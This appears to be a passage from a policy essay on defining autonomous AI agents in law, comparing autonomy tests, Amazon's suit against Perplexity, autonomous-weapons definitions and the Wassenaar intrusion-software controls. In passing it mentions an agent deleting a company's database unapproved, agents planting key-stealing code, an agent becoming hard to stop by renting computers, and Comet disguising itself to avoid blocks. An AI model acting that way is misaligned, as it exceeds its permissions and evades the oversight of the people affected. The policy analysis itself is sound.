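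The port shows how the definitions conflict. It resembles Drexler's standard example of a service because it was a translation with a fixed source and a clear end. But a limit of 50 actions in a row would almost certainly have stopped it many times. Under an aggregation rule, it would count as about 50 separate sequences if the rule counted by workflow, but only one if it counted by goal.

A user-role scale would also be hard to apply, because the engineer may have directed some parts closely and left others alone. Cihon and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Dream Team and GraphRAG, two applications built with AutoGen. In each, one subagent consults a person, but the subagents that carry out the work do not.

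### Five tests applied to two products

The table applies five rules: Drexler's bounds, a ban on agents at Level 4 or above on Feng and colleagues' user-role scale, a limit of 50 actions in a row, Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban on long-term planning agents, and a ban on models with a 50% time horizon above six hours. The thresholds are illustrative. For Claude Code, the table compares the default setting with full automatic approval while the user is away. In the first Comet case, the shopper watches the Assistant find a product and then buys it personally. In the second, the shopper leaves the Assistant to place the order.

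| Test | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, automatic approval | Comet finds a product | Comet places the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's bounds | Permitted for a specific job, since the work stops when the approvals stop | Depends on the request: "fix this bug" has an end, "keep improving the app" does not | Permitted: the task ends when it finds the product | Permitted if the shopper sets a spending limit |
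| Ban from Level 4 | Permitted: the user can redirect every step, so Level 3 or below | Probably prohibited: it works alone until it needs access or a decision | Permitted: the shopper can take over the browser, so about Level 3 | Prohibited: Level 4 if it stops for a sign-off, Level 5 if it never does |
| 50 actions in a row | Permitted: each approval restarts the count | Short jobs permitted, long ones prohibited | Probably permitted: a search takes few steps | Probably permitted: a checkout adds only a few more |
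| Ban on long-term planners | Probably permitted: it plans one coding job | Probably permitted, for the same reason | Permitted: it plans nothing beyond the search | Permitted: it plans nothing beyond the purchase |
| Six-hour time horizon | Prohibited with Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours | Prohibited with the same model | Depends on the model Perplexity uses | Depends on the model Perplexity uses |

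No column has the same result under every test. The capability threshold prohibits Claude Code even when a person approves each command, and may permit Comet to spend a shopper's money unsupervised. The Level 4 ban permits that use of Claude Code and prohibits that use of Comet.

Some of the answers are close calls. Anthropic could argue that Claude Code with automatic approval is only at Level 3, because it still consults the user about which approach to take, as a Level 3 agent does. A prosecutor would reply that nobody was there to consult. But Feng and colleagues grade an agent by its design, not by whether the user is paying attention, so Anthropic would have a reasonable case.

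Under the action limit, the same product in the same setting could be permitted on one turn and prohibited on another. A 45-second turn would exceed 50 actions only if the agent acted more than once a second, but a 45-minute turn would exceed the limit if the agent acted more than once every 54 seconds. Users could break the law by asking for something harder than usual, often without knowing in advance that they would. Anthropic can count the actions in Claude Code, but it couldn't apply the limit to the agents its customers build because it has no reliable way to tell which requests on its public interface belong to the same session.

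The ban on long-term planners does not cover anything in the table. This is roughly what Cohen and colleagues would want, since neither product has a goal that lasts for months. But the result depends on the task as well as the software, because a developer could give Claude Code a year-long project and a notes file.

Whether an agent is permitted can depend more on its model than on its settings. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, so the six-hour threshold would permit Claude Code with that model and prohibit it with the next version. The result would be the same even if a customer turned off every approval.

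### What a strict line would remove

A six-hour threshold would remove a product many people depend on. A later Anthropic analysis, with data to April 2026, found that Claude Code's users averaged 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Coding agents would not disappear, because firms could switch to weaker models.

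A ban starting at Level 4 would do less damage. Anthropic could keep selling Claude Code if it disabled full automatic approval, and for a 45-second job the extra clicks would be a minor nuisance. The ban would mostly affect long jobs and experienced users, who chose automatic approval in over 40% of sessions. The effect on other companies' agents could be larger. Only 73% of tool calls on the public interface appeared to have a person involved in some way, so a rule requiring one would affect at least a quarter of them. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but Feng and colleagues also have doubts about routine approvals.

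Regulating only the default setting would change nothing in Claude Code. The default already requires approval, and users turn it off.

### What a lenient line would leave

A ban starting at Level 5, or at a time horizon of 24 hours, would still allow the sale of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in either setting. It would also allow most of the activity in Anthropic's data, which looks fairly harmless. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Reminding people about meetings scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. A strict rule on autonomy would prohibit many agents of this kind for little benefit.

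But some of what a lenient line would leave is more worrying. One group, agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Making a profit has no natural end, so this is closer to the open-ended goal that concerned Drexler than anything in Claude Code or Comet. The low risk score is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because it rates single tool calls, not the combined effect of months of trades. Anthropic also doesn't know whether the trades were real.

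The riskiest group in the published examples involved planting hidden code to steal access keys. It scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many of these cases were security tests. Hacking law would already apply to any that were not.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

None of the five tests determines whose act it is when an agent acts with a customer's password. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how hacking law applies to such an agent, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

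Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, a label that browsers send to websites, so Amazon couldn't use the string to recognise and block it. In October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) called on Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and its California equivalent.

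In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which was on hold during the appeal. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer's permission isn't enough to give an agent the right to access Amazon's store.

On appeal, Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent it navigation instructions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address. A scale of autonomy would put those two functions far apart, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August without needing one. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court read the statute as applying to a person or company that accesses a computer. The court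 reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", and that it was the shopper who accessed Amazon.

The court was also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same rule would apply to a prohibition on agents, so a vague definition would probably cover less than its drafters hoped. If the statute made it an offence to "run" a prohibited agent, the shopper might be the offender under the court's reasoning. To reach the company, the legislature would have to name the developer or provider expressly.

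The decision is narrow, since the court said it was not creating a legal regime for agentic AI and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Amazon may still restrict its customers' use of agents through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the opinion as an invitation to examine how much a provider does to help its users. In his view, the provider would at some point become the legally relevant actor, but he calls that line "undefined and currently invisible". A legislature that draws a line between services and agents could easily leave courts to draw a second one, between the people who use an agent and the company that runs part of it.

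Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene again and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, telling customers that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke its conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had said that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

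Amazon considers an agent unacceptable unless Amazon has agreed to it. This rule is easy to apply, at least when the agent identifies itself, but it has nothing to do with how autonomous or capable the agent is. The custodial user agent in Senator Warner's bill also depends on permission, but the user's permission would be enough for a registered agent to access the store.

At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, as Eslinger reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on the user's own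 computer making the connection to Amazon. If the Assistant connects differently on a phone, a court could decide differently who accessed Amazon, even if the shopper's request and the product received were the same.

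## What came of defining autonomous weapons?

Defence ministries and diplomats have already had to define machines that act without a person's approval. Their task was easier in one respect than defining a software agent, because attacking a target matters far more than anything else a weapon does. A definition can therefore be based on who or what chooses the target, without covering how the weapon navigates or how long it runs.

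### Four definitions

The US Department of Defense has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is still autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although it may track them, steer itself toward them and time the shot.

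The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same test. Since 2021 it has described autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Such a weapon attacks when its sensors find something that matches a stored description. As the Turkish news outlet Anews explains, the person who launched it may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

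A United Nations expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Days later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced late changes, some of them fundamental, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Because of those changes, the December wording is only a guide to what the group adopted.

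China has proposed a much narrower category, the "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, no person controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that take it beyond what people expected.

### Three weapons

Suppose a warship has a close-in defence gun that, in automatic mode, finds incoming missiles by radar and fires at them, though a sailor can switch it off. A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensor finds a certain type of military radar, then dives onto it, and its operator can call it back. A third weapon is a small drone whose pilot chooses a tank on a video screen and locks onto it. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone flies the rest of the way alone.

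| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UN draft, December 2025 | China's "unacceptable" category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous | Autonomous, if a gun aimed at missiles counts as lethal | Outside: the crew can stop it |
| Loitering munition | Autonomous, and needs senior review | Autonomous | Autonomous | Outside: the operator can call it back |
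| Drone that loses contact | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside: a person chose the tank | Probably outside, for the same reason | Outside: a person chose the tank |

The munition's operator has chosen a type of radar, which doesn't count as selecting a target under the US directive. Choosing a particular model of tank wouldn't count either, but choosing a particular formation of tanks would. If the munition instead sent back video and attacked only the radar its operator picked, it would be semi-autonomous. But a weapon with both modes still needs the review for autonomous weapons, unless an exemption applies.

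The drone's classification depends on what its designers let it do if it loses sight of the tank. If it can search for another tank and attack that one, it can select a target, so it is an autonomous weapon even on flights where it never loses sight of the first one. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator if it cannot complete an attack as its commander intended, and a drone without a link to its operator can only stop.

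*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that most uncrewed systems become useless when they lose their link to an operator, so armies have a strong reason to let them continue alone. It also shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Asking who selected the target would settle more than arguing over whether a system is "fully" autonomous.

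China's category excludes all three weapons, and probably almost any weapon an army would want to buy. If a weapon must have all five features, adding an off-switch exempts it from the category, just as adding a working comment box would take an agent out of Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on this category would change very little.

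### A definition that triggers a review

Three senior officials must approve an American autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They check that its design lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it keeps its attacks within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change substantially, it needs a new review.

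The directive then exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects, not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also by firing only at objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

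The ship's gun is exempt from the review as long as it fires at missiles. The exemption would be much harder to apply if the gun fired at a crewed speedboat. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that US policy doesn't prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". The lack of a ban is also why the definition can be broad. It covers a type of gun that navies consider ordinary, and the exemptions then remove the gun from review. If the drafters got an exemption wrong, the result would be an unnecessary meeting or a missed one, whereas the same mistake in a criminal prohibition could send a designer to prison.

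It is hard to say whether the review has restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional report as saying that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the reviews were secret. Developers may also have kept their designs semi-autonomous to avoid review, as carmakers stop just short of Level 3. The directive's 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review, but according to Breaking Defense it imposed no major new limits. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic feared that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop.

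In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public announcement of a new text. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions because people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant.

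CSIS wants the update to apply the definition to any software that selects and engages targets, whether it runs inside the munition or commands it from elsewhere. For example, a program could combine reports from hundreds of sensors, choose a target and send a drone that only flies where the program directs it. An inspector who examined only the drone would find that it can't select targets, and a lawyer might argue that the program isn't a weapon. An autonomous agent could likewise be assembled from permitted parts. The UN draft's phrase "functionally integrated combination" may already cover the drone example by treating the program and the drone as one system.

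### Human judgment or human control?

Many campaigners think the US Defense Department directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too weak. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and the directive lets officials decide how much judgment is appropriate for each weapon. Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", by which they generally mean that someone must understand what the weapon is likely to do and be able to limit or stop it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

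Both phrases are standards, and neither gives a clear answer for the ship's gun. The sailor can switch it off but may have only seconds to recognise a mistake. Yet a captain who turns it on only when the sea around the ship is empty may have more real control than an analyst who approves targets from a list all day.

American practice may be moving from human approval to human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a person is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. Monitoring could satisfy the directive, which already provides for weapons that an operator only supervises, but it would be meaningful control only if the person monitoring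 had enough time and information to intervene.

The expert group's final text includes both "control" and "human judgment". Governments could agree on these terms partly because they remained free to interpret them. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that the terms create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia also supports human control but thinks each state should decide what form it takes.

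The ICRC (2026) made more concrete proposals in a working paper for the group's last session. It recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allowing others to target only objects that are military by nature. They could attack a tank, for example, but not a house that soldiers happened to be using. The gun and the munition could both remain lawful. An inspector could check much of a weapon's compliance by reading its stored target descriptions, without having to decide how much control was meaningful.

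### Who wanted what in Geneva

By the end of 2026, governments were much closer to agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is than on what to do about it. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) named the definition as one of the main disagreements and said the group might well fail to reach consensus. The group reached consensus eleven months later, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described this as agreement among all 128 states parties on the basic elements for defining the weapons and their use. But these were elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so accepting the description did not require any government to give up a weapon.

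The treaty's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the group's text. Beforehand, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states willing to use it as the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

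Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria warned that another mandate only for discussion would resolve nothing. Britain and China took a middle position, supporting further work under a mandate that every party could accept.

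Since the treaty's members decide by consensus, one objector could have blocked any mandate. The compromise gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and then recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. According to another Anews report, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

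Those states could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A treaty made there might have a stronger definition, but it wouldn't bind the military powers that refused to join. Negotiators of a treaty on AI agents would face the same choice, and the countries with the leading developers would have the most reason to stay out.

### Anthropic's contract and Senator Slotkin's bill

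Anthropic tried to limit military use of its models by agreement with the Pentagon. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes their dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibited using AI to decide autonomously to kill a target, but Anthropic thought the guidelines left loopholes. Anthropic had grounds for concern about weapons, since Directive 3000.09 contains no such prohibition and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive itself. The Pentagon ended the contract and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued over the designation.

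It is easier to define autonomy precisely in a contract for one product than to write a definition for every system in the country. But the customer can go to another supplier, and a supplier may not be able to see how a secret customer uses the model. The June memorandum made such terms riskier for companies by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A better definition of autonomy would not have helped Anthropic much if the government objected to any limit set by a supplier.

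Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would put limits into a statute, which the Pentagon couldn't revise by itself. According to BGR's summary, the bill would forbid using AI to apply lethal force "without human input", or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon on its own. If the bill used only those words for the first prohibition, a court would have to decide what counts as human input. If launching the loitering munition counts, the munition is lawful even when it hunts people, but if a person must approve each target, it is unlawful. The directive avoids this ambiguity with the words "once activated" and "further", which make clear that switching the weapon on isn't enough.

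The nuclear prohibition is much easier to apply because the act it bans is rare and unmistakable. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the boundary between them may matter less.

### Defining an agent by its critical functions

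A statute modeled on the weapons definitions could cover any AI system that, once started, can choose and carry out a critical act without further human intervention. The law would then not need to grade an agent's autonomy as a whole. The legislature would list the critical acts, such as paying money, deleting stored data or giving the system new access. Unlike a ban on the acts themselves, this would leave them lawful when a person chooses them.

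This definition would exclude the unsupervised calculator and the invoice checker. It would cover the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and also the scheduled assistant if its permissions let it delete the firm's files. The approval step for code changes would make no difference, since nobody approves the deletions. The definition would cover Comet when it placed an order on its own, but not when it only found the product.

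The American rule about types of targets would also be useful in a law on AI agents. A user who tells an agent to "delete the old files" has approved a type of file, much as the munition's operator chose a type of radar, while a user who approves the deletion of 12 named files has chosen the targets. A statute that required users to approve specific targets would prevent them from approving everything in advance with one sentence.

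Other parts of the directive would be harder to apply to AI agents. Its rule on weapons with two modes would classify Claude Code as autonomous even when a user approves its actions, because users can turn approvals off. That might be reasonable if the only consequence were a review, but a ban would also remove the supervised product. The Pentagon also buys few enough weapons for senior officials to consider each one. A regulator could hardly review every agent, or repeat the review whenever a software update changed one substantially.

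The larger difficulty is that an agent may have no single act comparable to firing. A gun has to fire before it hurts anyone, but an agent could become very hard to stop through months of ordinary steps, such as renting computers, without doing anything on the list. If the legislature added renting a computer to the list, the law would also cover software that rents extra capacity when a website is busy.

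"Choose" would also need interpretation. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates were still working on the ICRC's wording for the "critical functions" of weapons in September 2025, even though the critical act is much clearer with weapons. In the PocketOS case, a defendant could argue that deleting the database was only a means of carrying out the user's choice, just as steering is only a means of reaching a chosen tank. The reply, based on the directive, would be that the operator has to select the particular target, and nobody had selected that database.

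The directive doesn't apply this test to software agents. It excludes cyberspace capabilities and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system. A military AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid would need no senior review under the directive, no matter how long it had worked unattended.

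## What did a vague definition of intrusion software cost?

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added items related to "intrusion software" to their control list. Campaigners hoped this would keep spyware away from governments that use it against dissidents. But the wording also seemed to cover much of the work done to protect computers, and a corrected version did not take effect in the United States until March 2022.

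### A shared list and 41 national laws

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 41 members require companies to get licences for the listed exports rather than banning them, and the members report transfers to one another, Guest wrote for SciDev.Net. The arrangement is not a treaty, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* says it has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Members apply the list through their own laws and at their own discretion, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement itself.

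New wording therefore takes effect at different times in different countries. New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* contrasts Israel, whose export law refers to the list "as periodically updated", with South Africa, whose law referred to the 2010 version and would not cover later additions until someone amended it. Automatic adoption closes loopholes quickly, but it leaves a country no time to notice a mistake in the wording.

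The case for controls was based on two European products, Hacking Team's Remote Control System and Gamma International's FinFisher, which let police take over a suspect's computer or phone. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* mentions reports that the Ethiopian government had used European spyware to spy on people in the United States and Britain. Britain proposed the new entry, originally called "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", as Omanovic (2013) explained in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*.

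### What the definition covered

Software must meet both parts of the definition. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". One such countermeasure is address space layout randomisation, which places a program's components at unpredictable locations in memory. Second, the software must either extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

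This functional definition describes what software does, without reference to spying or the computer owner's consent. Its notes explicitly exclude some types of software, including debuggers (tools for finding faults in programs), copy-protection software and software for tracking lost equipment.

The members controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (technical know-how) for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. According to Just Security, experts involved in the negotiations said they had wanted to restrict the trade in large surveillance systems, not to control exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) or rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence).

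| Item | Position under the 2013 wording |
|---|---|
| Spyware on a victim's phone | Intrusion software, but not itself controlled |
| The console that installs the spyware and collects the data | Controlled |
| A product that attacks a company's network, at the company's request, to find its weaknesses | Controlled, on the US government's reading in 2015 |
| A private report telling a foreign manufacturer how to exploit a flaw in its product | Probably controlled, as technology for developing intrusion software |
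| The same report published for anyone to read | Outside US export rules, which exempt published technology |

The contrast between the last two rows is perverse, because a researcher could describe a flaw publicly, where criminals could read it, but might need a licence to warn the manufacturer privately. One researcher complained about this requirement on their blog, RCE Security.

A drafter could copy this structure for AI agents by controlling "software specially designed for the generation, operation or delivery of autonomous agents" rather than the agents themselves. That would cover AutoGen, a framework that many harmless applications use. It would probably also cover the software that inspectors use to run and test agents.

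### Three ordinary tools

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and three co-authors argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ...* (2014) that the definition described basic techniques of software engineering.

Bratus and colleagues give the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's functions and redirects them to other code, and say it "squarely fits" the definition. Programmers use Detours to repair, monitor and debug software, and malware writers use it too. "Squarely fits" seems too strong, because changing an execution path satisfies only the second part of the definition. A prosecutor would still have to show that Microsoft had designed Detours to avoid detection or defeat a countermeasure.

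Hot-patching tools are a better example. They repair a program while it is running, which matters for servers that can't stop. The computer randomises the locations of components in memory, so the tool has to search for the faulty one. That search defeats a protective countermeasure, and inserting the repair changes the program's execution path. On a literal reading, the tool meets both parts of the definition.

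Automatic exploit generation is the clearest case. A program searches other software for a way to seize control of it, then writes a working exploit. Developers use the results to decide which faults to repair first, because a working exploit proves that a fault is dangerous. Bratus told Engadget in *Weaponizing code* (2015) that claiming a vulnerability exists without a working exploit would be like a physicist claiming a phenomenon without experiments. The Wassenaar list controlled software for the "generation" of intrusion software, a description that fits these programs.

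The exclusions didn't solve the problem because they named finished products, while the definition described techniques. Debuggers were exempt, for instance, but Bratus and colleagues thought a court might not recognise a component of one as a debugger if a developer released it separately, without a user interface. A law on agents that exempted "chatbots" and "coding assistants" would likewise protect the products on sale when the legislature voted, but not the components developers use to build later ones.

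*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) accepts that defining a technology by its own features is appealing because nobody has to judge intent, but argues that this approach fails for software. Privacy International, which supported controls, also saw the difficulty. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* explains that a listed item needs a clear and objective specification, which is harder to write when surveillance products use the same techniques as ordinary ones.

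Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software designed to send out data it didn't create, unless the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator has given informed permission. This definition would cover spyware but not the hot-patching tool, which sends nothing. But it would miss a tool that only destroyed files. It also exempts data a system supplies as part of "routine and expected behavior", a phrase lawyers could dispute at length.

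A similar definition for agents would be based on missing permission instead of a tool loop or a memory. It might cover an agent that opened accounts or used computers without their owners' consent. It would exclude the scheduled assistant, however long it ran, if the assistant stayed on its firm's machines. The definition would therefore suit a legislature concerned about intrusion better than one concerned about long-term planning.

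### From the 2015 proposal to the 2022 rule

On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export regulator, proposed a rule to apply the new controls. The rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It expressly covered both products for testing a network's defences and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. The bureau would normally have refused licences for items with rootkit or "zero-day" capabilities (the latter exploit flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed). It could also have demanded parts of an applicant's source code.

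The bureau expected to soften the rule by granting broad licences to certain kinds of customers. It also admitted that it didn't know how the rule would affect businesses, so it published a proposal and asked for comments.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2021), many commenters said that the entries covered more than intended and did not describe their target accurately. Many also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business and warned that the control on development technology could cripple research. The bureau published answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) wrote in his comment that the answers fixed neither the breadth nor the ambiguity of the entries.

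The burden would have been heaviest for people working alone. The Register (2015) reported that a company like Boeing could afford specialist export lawyers but a single researcher could not. Applicants also had to be legal adults, and Katie Moussouris of HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports, said security research was "increasingly a young person's game".

The US government decided against amending the proposal, because the trouble lay in the international text. It went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement published three main changes:

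- "Command and control" replaced the broader words "operation" and "communication with" in the description of the controlled systems.
- A new note exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- Another note exempted products limited to basic software updates.

These changes narrowed what the members controlled but left the two-part definition of intrusion software in place. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) later reviewed the debate and still found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously.

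The United States took nearly four more years to publish an interim rule, on 21 October 2021. This time the bureau received only 12 comments, which suggests the changes had met most of the objections. It moved the start date from January to 7 March 2022 so that it could prepare more guidance, and published the final text on 26 May.

More than eight years passed between the original wording and a corrected American rule. Correcting the international list took the first four, although the members renegotiated the wording only in 2016 and 2017. Changes to the list need consensus, and members approve them once a year. A treaty on AI agents could have the same problem, and its subject would change faster. If the time horizons METR measures keep growing at their recent pace, a badly chosen threshold could be useless before the treaty's members next meet. Negotiators could put the definition in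 an annex that a technical body can amend quickly, although governments might hesitate to let that body decide what their companies may build.

### How the exemptions for defenders work

The members defined vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. They defined cyber incident response as giving such people the information they need about an attack. These definitions protect a researcher who warns a manufacturer, but are less helpful to two researchers who compare attack techniques before either has a particular flaw to report.

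Commenters raised this point in 2021. The bureau replied that much of what they described, such as sharing the tactics of malicious attackers, had never needed a licence (Federal Register, 2022). It promised to clarify this in guidance but did not change the definitions. That answer may be correct, but it helps only researchers who know about the guidance and trust it.

The exemptions cover only technology, so products for testing a network's defences need a separate licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. It allows exports to most countries without a licence, subject to several limits:

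- It doesn't apply to the most heavily sanctioned countries.
- It generally excludes government customers in a longer list of countries.
- Private customers in some of those countries are also excluded, but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can still receive most of the controlled items.
- Nobody may use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the item will affect an information system without its owner's, operator's or administrator's authorisation.

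An American exporter therefore has to consider who is buying and whether the owner of the targeted system has agreed. The functional definition left out these questions about use. *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), from the law firm Wiley, quotes the department's aim to ensure that American companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices". A test based on the customer and the use fits that aim much better than one based on execution paths.

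How much the exception helps is less clear. The bureau estimated that exporters would make 1,060 shipments a year under the new entries for intrusion software and that 1,010 of them would qualify. By that estimate, exporters would need about 21 times as many licences for these items without the exception. But DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception so dependent on the facts that it would be useful for only a narrow subset of exports. The bureau's figures are rough extrapolations from general trade data, and the law firm gave no figures for its view.

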